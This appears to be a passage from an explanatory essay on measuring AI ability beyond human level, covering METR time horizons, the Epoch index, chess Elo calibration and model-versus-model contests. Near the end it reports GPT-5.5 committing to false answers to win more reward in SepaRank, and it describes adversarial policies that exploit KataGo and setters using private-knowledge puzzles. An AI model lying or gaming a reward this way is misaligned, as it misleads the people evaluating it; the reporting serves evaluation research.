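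The comparison with measuring a building in feet is fair for the choice of unit. But we can measure in feet because we can lay them end to end, and ten of them make the same length wherever we start. We have no such way to add difficulties. Suppose two problems are both at level 5, meaning that one person in 100,000 can solve each. If the people who can solve the first were no more likely than anyone else to solve the second, only one person in 10 billion could solve both, and the pair would be at level 10. In reality, the same people tend to solve both, so the pair may be only slightly above level 5.

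Volume comes closest to working like length, because time can be added. A rubric can easily include a task that would take a competent person a thousand years, and evaluators who measure AI systems by time horizon rely on a similar idea. A rubric for knowledge is much harder to write, because people would have to describe a degree of understanding that nobody has and then recognise a question that requires it. Human raters can also tell whether a language model has rated a school question sensibly, but they can't check its ratings in this way for questions they don't understand.

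### One ladder for people and machines

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption behind all of this, that people and AI systems belong on the same scale. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals across many environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no natural way to list them or decide how much each should count, so any single number for intelligence depends on somebody's choice of weights.

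Suppose a system is at level 9 in mathematics and level 1 in spatial reasoning, while a person is at level 4 in both. With equal weights, the system averages 5 and is ahead of the person, but if spatial reasoning counts double, it averages 3.7 and is behind. No fact about the system or the person determines which weights to use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such uneven profiles "strange intelligence" and expect AI systems to keep having them, because machines have different designs and histories from ours.

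People show the same unevenness, but to a smaller degree. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability they infer from this the g-factor. The g-factor is why we can use an IQ to infer something about a person beyond their skill at the test's puzzles. An AI system that scores 130 on the same puzzles may not have the other abilities that usually go with that score in people. The Canary Institute's post refers readers to a counterargument, Gabriel Alfour's *There is no IQ for AI*, which argues that AI systems have no coherent IQ or g-factor.

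The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of how narrow a skill can be. A word problem asks how many kiwis somebody picked over three days and adds the irrelevant detail that five were smaller than average. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added than on the originals. Stronger models may well ignore the small kiwis, but it would be a mistake to assume so just because they can solve Olympiad problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to failures. People fall for optical illusions, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

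A language model that does better than others on one benchmark often does better on the rest, so the claim that AI has no g-factor goes too far if it means that AI systems' abilities are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies that looked for common factors in many models' benchmark results. One, led by Burnell, found three factors, which seemed to correspond to reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The other found a single general factor. Such a factor helps to rank models against each other, but it doesn't put them on a human scale. It could reflect something like the computing power used in training, and a model that is twice as far along it need not be closer to a person in every respect.

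### Separate scales

Evaluators can answer part of the objection by reporting several scores instead of one. ADeLe reports a profile of levels, one for each kind of demand. Burnell and colleagues propose ten scales, covering faculties such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system could then score far above people in knowledge and below them in attention, without anyone having to decide how to average the two. Zhou and colleagues also use ADeLe's profiles to predict whether a model will answer a particular new question correctly, so evaluators should be able to detect a scale that describes AI systems badly from its poor predictions.

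People still choose the scales. Zhou and colleagues accept that every list of abilities reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that a list based on human psychology may leave out whatever machines do that humans don't.

Their objection also applies within a single scale, because they expect that even in one field a system may combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. If a system solves problems at level 7 in logical reasoning but fails some at level 2, giving it a single level for logical reasoning is misleading. Evaluators can check for this by plotting how often the system succeeds at each level. Romero and colleagues cite an earlier study of simple tasks such as additions and anagrams, in which models failed more often on the items people found harder, and success fell along the S-shaped curve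 that item response theory predicts. When the curve has that shape, it makes sense to say that a system has reached a certain level. If the curve is nearly flat, the system's failures have little to do with what people find difficult, and its position on a human scale is a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

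## Can difficulty be measured when nobody can do the task?

A scale based on the share of people who succeed, like the one Romero and colleagues propose for the world's population, ends at the hardest task anybody can do. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury freezes at about −39°C and boils at about 357°C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in the coldest Siberian winters and in a pottery kiln. In *Inventing temperature*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2004) describes how scientists extended the scale in both directions over about a century.

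### Past both ends of the mercury thermometer

According to NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F (−84°C) on an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743. He trusted his thermometer because he thought it couldn't mislead him as his senses could. But the mercury had frozen. A second mercury thermometer would have frozen too, so comparing the two wouldn't have revealed the error.

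In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet compared instruments that work on different principles. He measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current from a junction of two metals. Six alcohol thermometers all gave readings within half a degree of that, and Pouillet had also checked the thermocouple against a thermometer that used the expansion of air. The modern value is −38.8°C.

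To measure very high temperatures, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood used the fact that clay shrinks when fired. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains that he moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest gap of a brass gauge, heated them in the kiln, and then read off how far along the narrowing gauge they would fit. He could not convert his degrees to Fahrenheit by comparing clay with mercury directly, because mercury boils long before clay starts to shrink. Instead, he compared the expansion of silver with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He calculated that one Wedgwood degree equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees.

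| Melting point of | Wedgwood degrees | Wedgwood's conversion (°F) | Other early methods (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,000–2,233 | 1,763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,450–2,548 | 1,984 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,301–2,590 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1,601–3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |

The conversion works only if silver expands and clay shrinks at a constant rate as the temperature rises, and clay does not shrink at a constant rate. By modern values, one of Wedgwood's degrees equalled about 26°F on average between his zero (a red heat visible in daylight) and the melting point of silver, but only about 4°F between the melting points of silver and cast iron.

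Chang points out that Wedgwood's critics couldn't prove that their own instruments were better. Air thermometers gave correct values only if air expands evenly. Calorimeters, which measure how much ice a hot object melts, gave correct values only if the object gives off the same heat for each degree it cools. The main strength of these methods was that they roughly agreed with each other. Their values in the table differ, but all of them put the melting point of gold at about half of Wedgwood's figure or less. It would be surprising if their different assumptions were all wrong and still produced such similar errors.

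Chang sets two conditions for extending a scale. The old and new methods should give consistent results where both work (the condition of overlap), and results in the new range should conform to whatever people already know about it. The frozen mercury in Siberia suggests a third condition, that instruments built on different principles should agree in the new range. We can apply the same test to scales for AI ability.

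### Measuring difficulty by working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that two hours and eight hours average to four. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

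P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, plus a slope for each system that determines how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, which roughly matches its results, the formula predicts a success rate of 82 percent on one-hour tasks, 50 percent on 12-hour tasks and 33 percent on 40-hour tasks. The 40-hour prediction is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

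Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

The fit can give strange results this close to the end of the data. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

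METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months. METR published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

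### Is each doubling the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a step from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI systems. It estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 systems and compared it with how long the tasks take humans.

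Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Like Wedgwood's degrees, doublings of task length are unequal steps, though the problem seems confined to one part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating the check whenever METR adds longer tasks.

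Human time also predicts difficulty only on average. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third.

### Tasks that no person finished

If nobody has completed a task, whether because every attempt failed or because nobody tried, METR has no time to record, so a researcher estimates how long the task would take, sometimes with an expert's help. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the task lengths came from experts because the measured times were missing or invalid.

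METR can check its estimates against measured times on the tasks that have both. From those times, it infers that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. METR thinks its longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest estimates are likely to include many overestimates. Correcting for errors in task length might lower the leading systems' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

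Failed attempts suggest an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful times, so people who worked for hours and gave up don't count. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. If all the task lengths were too high by the same factor, the horizons would be too, and the rate of growth would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

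The overlap check can't cover tasks nobody can do, because it requires somebody to finish them. If mathematicians have worked on a problem for fifty years without solving it, we can't tell whether they needed another year or another century. Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, argued in 1927 that measuring a length with a ruler and measuring it by the travel time of light are different concepts and should have different names. By that standard, timing a programmer and asking an expert how long a programmer would take are different measurements, even though METR plots both in hours.

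Human time also means something different for very long tasks. If a horizon of 40 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career, in a little over three years. Nobody could do a task that long alone. A team could, but its total hours would depend on how many people joined and how well they shared the work. Short tasks can't simply be added up to make a long one either. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

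Cost is a more immediate limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Even with enough money, development time is a limit. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, by METR staff, reports that AI systems had already partly mastered MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, while METR and the research group Epoch AI were still developing it.

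### Ability and difficulty from the same scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, doesn't require data on how long humans take to do a task. It combines scores from many benchmarks, using a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed. The method applies the Rasch model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, but also multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope specific to each benchmark.

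Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. System A scores 73 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second, so its ability is one unit above the difficulty of the first and equal to that of the second. System B takes only the second benchmark and scores 27 percent, which puts its ability one unit below A's. We can predict that B would score 50 percent on the first benchmark, which it never took. With many systems and benchmarks, a computer fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once.

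The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. The index's zero and unit are therefore conventions, as on the Celsius scale. But 0°C is tied to the freezing point of water, and the index has no such outside reference point. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a drawback they must accept to combine so many benchmarks.

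In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the systems, but we can't conclude that the two-point gaps between them are equal improvements in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, the way temperature has degrees Celsius. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks are used. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164.

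Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, consider this way of combining benchmarks sound for extrapolating AI progress. It has an advantage for very hard tasks, because it can give a benchmark a difficulty even if no person can solve any of its problems, as long as somebody can mark the answers and some AI system solves some of the problems. If every system scores zero, the benchmark has no finite difficulty, for the same reason that a perfect scorer has no finite ability.

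### Adding people to the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the same model, as if each group were an AI system, to give the numbers a meaning outside the index. The Policy Lab estimated each group's ability from scores in published studies.

| Group or system | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
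| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| *Gemini 2.5 Pro* | *2.54* |
| *GPT-5, the strongest system in the data* | *2.81* |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

These figures use the scale from the original research, not the one on which GPT-6 Astra scores 166.

The top-performer level is based on two scores of 90 percent. The top player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, earned one. A three-time Olympiad gold medallist earned the other on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The medallist may have lost the other 10 percent mostly through careless mistakes, and neither score shows how well the best people would do on harder problems.

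In this model, a score of 90 percent means that ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by 2.2 divided by the slope. This gap is 1.1 units if the slope is 2, but 4.4 if it is 0.5. The slopes come almost entirely from AI systems' scores, so the estimated gap between the top human performer and the experts depends partly on how quickly AI systems have improved at guessing locations.

The committee level also rests on two numbers. In a FrontierMath contest, about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, working in teams, collectively solved 35 percent of the problems in four and a half hours with internet access. On a finance benchmark, human experts agreed with each other 79.6 percent of the time, but this rate doesn't measure how well they answered the questions.

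The Policy Lab forecasts that AI systems will reach the top-performer level around October 2027, with a 95 percent interval of May 2027 to March 2028. The interval does not include uncertainty about the level itself, which is probably the larger problem.

The newest systems are well past GPT-5, but we can't place them in this table because their index scores are on a different scale. On FrontierMath, one of the committee's two benchmarks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest level. The teams who solved 35 percent had different problems and only an afternoon, so the two scores don't measure the gap. Still, it would be surprising if the model were below the committee's level in mathematics. We don't know whether it has reached 4.53, and the answer wouldn't tell us much because that number is based on only two scores.

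### Do the instruments agree?

The human anchors fail the overlap test unless the Policy Lab leaves out some of the data. It removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including several common-sense tests that are easy for people but used to be hard for AI systems. With those tests included, the average human ranks above the domain expert, mainly because the average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests while the experts had taken hard science tests. The common-sense tests count as difficult in the model because AI systems did badly on them. Filling in the experts' missing scores with guesses moved most expert groups back above the average human. The Policy Lab openly limits its main results to technical and scientific skills, so the scale doesn't measure ability in general.

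The index correlates with METR's time horizons. This is some evidence for both measures, because only the time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans. But both rely largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train systems heavily on such tasks, so both measures could rise while other abilities lag behind.

Evaluators have begun to test those other abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tasks that require judgment. In the first, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the second, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on the organisation's own work. None met its standard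 for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

Naam (2026) measures the disagreement in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted models' index scores into time horizons at an 80 percent success rate and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, which extends a trend beyond the systems METR had measured. Much of it may also be real, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

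Wedgwood's critics could settle a similar disagreement by testing every instrument against melting silver. Evaluators have no such shared reference, since a company's daily work and METR's test suite are different tasks, and a system can be far better at one than the other. Naam's comparison is therefore a strong reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do any week of professional work, though it doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

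### Difficulty without people

Some evaluators judge difficulty by how much AI systems disagree about an answer. Another approach is to work out the difficulty from the problem itself. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of digits as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of 01 have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits require a program about as long as the digits themselves.

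This doesn't yet measure difficulty, because copying out random digits is easy and predicting them is impossible at any level of ability. Leonid Levin's version also counts the work needed to find an answer:

complexity = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program takes)

This measure applies in principle to tasks that no person can do, but nobody can calculate it for an unsolved problem. No general method finds the shortest program, and a long solution may have a much shorter alternative that nobody has found. An examiner can avoid this problem by writing problems with known solutions and making them larger.

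In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. An examiner can add discs indefinitely, and a simple program can check every move. The program that solves the puzzle hardly changes with the number of discs, but each extra disc doubles the number of steps, so Levin's measure rises by about one bit per disc.

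The scale has a clear unit and no ceiling, but it measures little beyond patience. Anyone who understands the rule for ten discs also knows how to move twenty, and only has to make a million moves without a mistake. An AI system may fail at twenty discs because it reached its output limit, or succeed by writing a ten-line program. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as one long task for much the same reason.

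In other families of problems, a larger case can even be easier. Fermat's last theorem holds that for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved the case n = 14 in 1832, but the first proof for n = 7, by Gabriel Lamé, came only in 1839. Every fourteenth power is also a seventh power, so a proof for n = 7 also covers n = 14, which means n = 14 can't be the harder case.

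## Can systems be ranked by testing them against each other?

Two systems can compete at a task, and an observer can record which one wins, even when nobody can say how hard the task is. Chess programmers have compared programs this way since the programs became too strong for human opponents. AI researchers now try to do the same with mathematics, code and general questions.

### From results to ratings

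Most of these rankings use a formula that Arpad Elo designed for American chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A has a rating of 2400 and B has 2000, the exponent is −1 and the result is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. A should therefore score about 91 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a win. A rating gap of 100 points predicts 64 percent. A computer finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that best predict the results.

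The Elo model is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question and different units, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so someone has to set at least one player's rating.

The formula also assumes that advantages add up. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A's odds against C are 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. Testers can therefore rate a program far above every person by comparing the best people with a slightly stronger program, comparing that program with a stronger one, and adding the gaps.

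### Keeping chess programs on the human scale

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, began rating programs in 1984. Its members played 20-game matches between programs at home. In a list of answers from about 1995, the association explained that such games give only relative ratings, valid among the computers that played. Its members had therefore also entered programs in serious tournaments, where the programs played several hundred games against people, and used the results to set the level of the whole list. But as the programs improved, meaningful games against people were becoming harder to arrange. By 2023 the list was based on 162,991 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

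Games against humans repeatedly showed that the list's ratings were too high. In *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a forum discussion among chess programmers and testers, the tester John Kominek reproduces a record showing that the association lowered the list seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total. The last correction took off 100 points because the top programs were rated too high compared with people.

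Kominek thinks engine scales are stretched compared with human ones. Strong human players do worse against much weaker people than the rating formula predicts, perhaps because they sometimes settle for a quick draw, whereas engines always play on. Computer Chess Index (2026) tries to connect its own engine ratings with those on the chess site Lichess by having some of its engines play there. It lists Stockfish 18 at 3582 on its own scale and 3018 on Lichess, and a much weaker Stockfish bot at 1427 and 1791. The gap between the two is 2,155 points on the index's scale but 1,227 on Lichess, so adding a fixed number to one rating won't convert it into the other.

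Suppose the world champion has a rating of 2800 and scores 24 percent against program A, which puts A at 3000. If B beats A, C beats B and D beats C, all by that same margin, D is rated 3600. Only the first match involved a person. If each 200-point lead over another program is worth only 150 points against people, D should be at 3450 on the human scale.

A match between the champion and D would hardly settle the question, because it would take hundreds of games to tell whether D is at 3450 or 3600. The champion should score about 2.3 points in 100 games if D is at 3450 and about 1 if D is at 3600. If the champion lost all 100, D would be at least 600 points ahead, with 95 percent confidence, but the result would set no upper limit on the lead, just as a perfect test score sets no upper limit on ability. SSDF considered matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless.

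Some rating lists set their scale using other lists. *Computer Ratings* (2020) explains that Chess.com set its scale by running a tournament against engines from an existing list. But existing lists disagree. A participant in the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* estimates that two popular lists differ by 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs, and has little data to show which is closer to human ratings.

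### Programs that no longer lose

A second problem is that chess has a ceiling of its own. Players generally expect a game between two perfect opponents to end in a draw, and the best programs already draw most of their games with each other. Kominek found that from version 12 onwards, Stockfish could always secure a draw in some of his test games. However strong the opponent, that limits how far ahead its rating can be:

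| Games the weaker program can always draw | Its lowest possible score | Largest possible rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 636 points |
| 20% | 10% | 382 points |
| 50% | 25% | 191 points |
| 90% | 45% | 35 points |

In the last row, even a program that never made a mistake would be only 35 points ahead. When ratings level off, the programs may have stopped improving, or chess results may no longer reflect the differences between them.

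Kominek also got implausible ratings when programs played only versions of themselves. In a 2023 experiment, he first had different engines play each other while examining up to about 262,000 positions per move. Above that limit, each version of Stockfish played only itself, with one side allowed to examine more positions than the other. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. A 400-point gap implies that the old versions would score 91 percent against the new ones, but Kominek expects that Stockfish 10 would lose badly.

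Kominek tested one of these predictions. Stockfish 10 had a somewhat higher rating than Stockfish 11 when each was rated on games against copies of itself, but when the two met with equal resources, Stockfish 11 scored 55.6 percent over 648 games. Stockfish 10 was unusually good at beating weaker copies of itself, which is little evidence of how it would do against other opponents. Kominek proposes having each version play many others, both stronger and weaker. SSDF had a similar rule in the 1990s, partly because programmers prepared opening moves to beat particular rivals.

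### Stronger than professionals, weaker than an amateur

Elo ratings put all players in a single order, but their results may not fit one. If three programs beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each winning 97 percent of its games against the next, all three would get the same rating and the formula would predict a 50 percent chance of winning for each side in every game.

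*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such a circle at the top level of Go. The researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself, and the new program drew it into play that those games had not prepared it for. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo set to play better than any professional, but it lost to human amateurs. Expert players could also learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Training KataGo to defend against the method did not remove the weakness.

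KataGo is still far better than professionals at ordinary Go, despite this one weakness. But its rating only predicts results against opponents like those it has already played, not how badly it might do against an unfamiliar one. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) similarly describes Elo ratings as valid only for the pool of players being considered.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that in some simple games Elo gets the order wrong even without a circle. Suppose A beats B 51 percent of the time, B beats C 99 percent of the time and A beats C 80 percent of the time. A should come first because it beats both of the others more often than it loses. But if all pairs play equally often, B gets the higher total score and the higher rating, because it beats C much more often than A does.

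### Models that set each other's problems

The rules of chess determine who has won, but a contest on general tasks also needs someone to supply the questions. In 1535, the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's and Fior solved none of his, so the public could see who was better without understanding the mathematics. Two groups have recently organised similar contests for language models.

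In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), two models compete over puzzles, each of which is a short computer program that checks an answer. One model writes the puzzle and supplies a solution, and the other tries to find its own. If the setter's solution fails the check, the solver gets a point. If the setter's solution passes but the solver fails, the setter gets the point, and if both succeed, the round is a draw. *The Token Games* reports 918 duels among 18 models, which cost about $2,400 and needed no person to write or mark the puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5's rating was fixed at 1000 only because its name came first alphabetically.

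GPT-5.4 came first with 1746 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1445, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of 85 percent for GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5. They were almost equally good at solving puzzles: GPT-5.4 solved 98.9 percent of the valid ones and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6 percent. GPT-5.4's lead came from setting puzzles, where it won 60 percent of its rounds and GPT-5.5 won 38 percent. Henniger and Poesia see the wide gap as an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, on which the two models are hard to separate. The gap is an advantage only if writing puzzles that other models fail to solve is an ability worth measuring.

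*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had each of 19 models write 30 mathematics problems and attempt the other models' problems. It fitted a Rasch model to the results, converted the estimates to Elo units, and weighted solving and writing problems equally. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. GPT-5.4 would be ahead if solving counted for more than about 74 percent of the overall rating. The two models' overall ratings are close enough for chance to explain their order.

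New models make the test harder. Problems by the two newest entrants were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier solvers 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the other models' problems. But about 39 percent of the valid problems can't be used to rank the solvers, because every solver got them right.

MathDuels also needs a referee, because a setter may have the wrong answer or write a problem that has none. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which was also one of the contestants. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the work on 414 problems, the two models agreed 97.5 percent of the time on whether to exclude a problem, and they agreed on the answers to the rest except for two. Xu and colleagues checked those two and found that each model had got one wrong. This is reassuring for problems that people can check, but on harder ones both models could make the same mistake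 without anyone noticing.

### "Please factorize N"

A setter can also win with a question that is easy only for whoever wrote it. It can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the opponent to factorize the result, N. Multiplying the primes takes a moment, but recovering them may be impossible in practice. The setter needs no more mathematical ability than the solver, only its notes. (The blog post *Measuring ASI* proposes that an AI system should set a test for people, where such problems might be useful.)

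This happened in The Token Games, where GPT-5.4 wrote a six-line puzzle that asked for a divisor of a large number. The intended answer was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known prime, and Grok 4.20 gave the wrong number. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, a way of scrambling data that is easy to do and hard to reverse, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography.

Henniger and Poesia ran a useful check by giving each model its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 could solve 332 of its 431 valid puzzles that had defeated an opponent, so most of its wins didn't depend on private notes. Neither GPT-5.4 nor its opponent could solve the other 99. Some of these may have been very hard but fair, and others may have been like factorizing N. A model may also guess a number it chose earlier because it tends to choose that number, and the check can't detect such habits.

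### Rewarding disagreement

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, published a method called SepaRank in July 2026 that is meant to make such questions worthless. A setter writes a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and commits to one of them. A panel of solvers doesn't see the committed answer. Each solver states a probability that it is 1. The scores are

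setter's reward = 4 × variance of the solvers' probabilities

solver's loss = (stated probability − committed answer)²

Suppose five solvers state 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.108, so the setter gets 0.43 out of a possible 1. If the committed answer is 1, the first solver loses 0.01 and the last loses 0.64. A solver that states 0.5 loses 0.25 whatever the answer is. The squared error gives solvers a reason to state what they believe. A solver that thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the answer is 1 can expect to lose 0.21 by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1.

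Now suppose the setter asks whether it is thinking of an even number, or whether the third digit of N's smaller prime factor is even. No solver can know, so sensible solvers all give a probability of 0.5. The variance is zero and the setter earns nothing. The setter can earn a reward only when the solvers' answers differ, so no referee has to know the right answer. Han and colleagues expect such differences mainly when the solvers differ in ability.

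A setter could earn rewards easily by always separating weak models from strong ones, which would leave the order at the top unclear. SepaRank therefore adjusts the panel every five rounds. Models that have done well become more likely to serve as solvers, so setters increasingly have to find questions that separate the top models. Every model keeps at least a small fixed chance of being chosen.

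The protection against private knowledge works only if the solvers know when they don't know. If four solvers answer 0.5 and an overconfident fifth answers 1, a meaningless question earns the setter 0.16. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, Han and colleagues' article about their method, reports that GPT-4o-mini was confidently wrong so often that its average loss was 0.388, worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. The adaptive panel should reduce this problem by calling on weak models less often.

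Strong models may be overconfident too when they have no answer key to learn from. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving. After about three weeks of attempts, 75 were still open, and other people had already solved six of the other 25. The model might have solved more with more time, but its forecasts were far too high on the kind of problem for which evaluators would need SepaRank.

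### GPT-5.5 lies and Claude Opus 4.8 explains

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in 10 games of 20 rounds. In each round, every model set one question for a panel of five others. In one version, the setter wrote a short Python program and committed to its output, and in the other it wrote a question in English. To save money, the researchers ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

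In every round, each model's results as setter and solver are converted into standard deviations above or below the field's average and then averaged, and the final score is the total over 20 rounds. *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, lists GPT-5.5 first in the program version with 12.9, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max with 3.3, and GPT-4o-mini last with −6.9. GPT-5.5's score works out to about 0.65 standard deviations above the field's average per round. With questions in English, the difference between the top two was small enough to be due to chance.

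Setters could commit to false answers. In the program version, 87 percent of committed answers matched the program's output, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much reward as the true ones. GPT-5.5 committed to a false answer 41 percent of the time. It used the same kind of program sometimes with a true answer and sometimes with a false one, so solvers who worked out the output disagreed with solvers who expected a lie.
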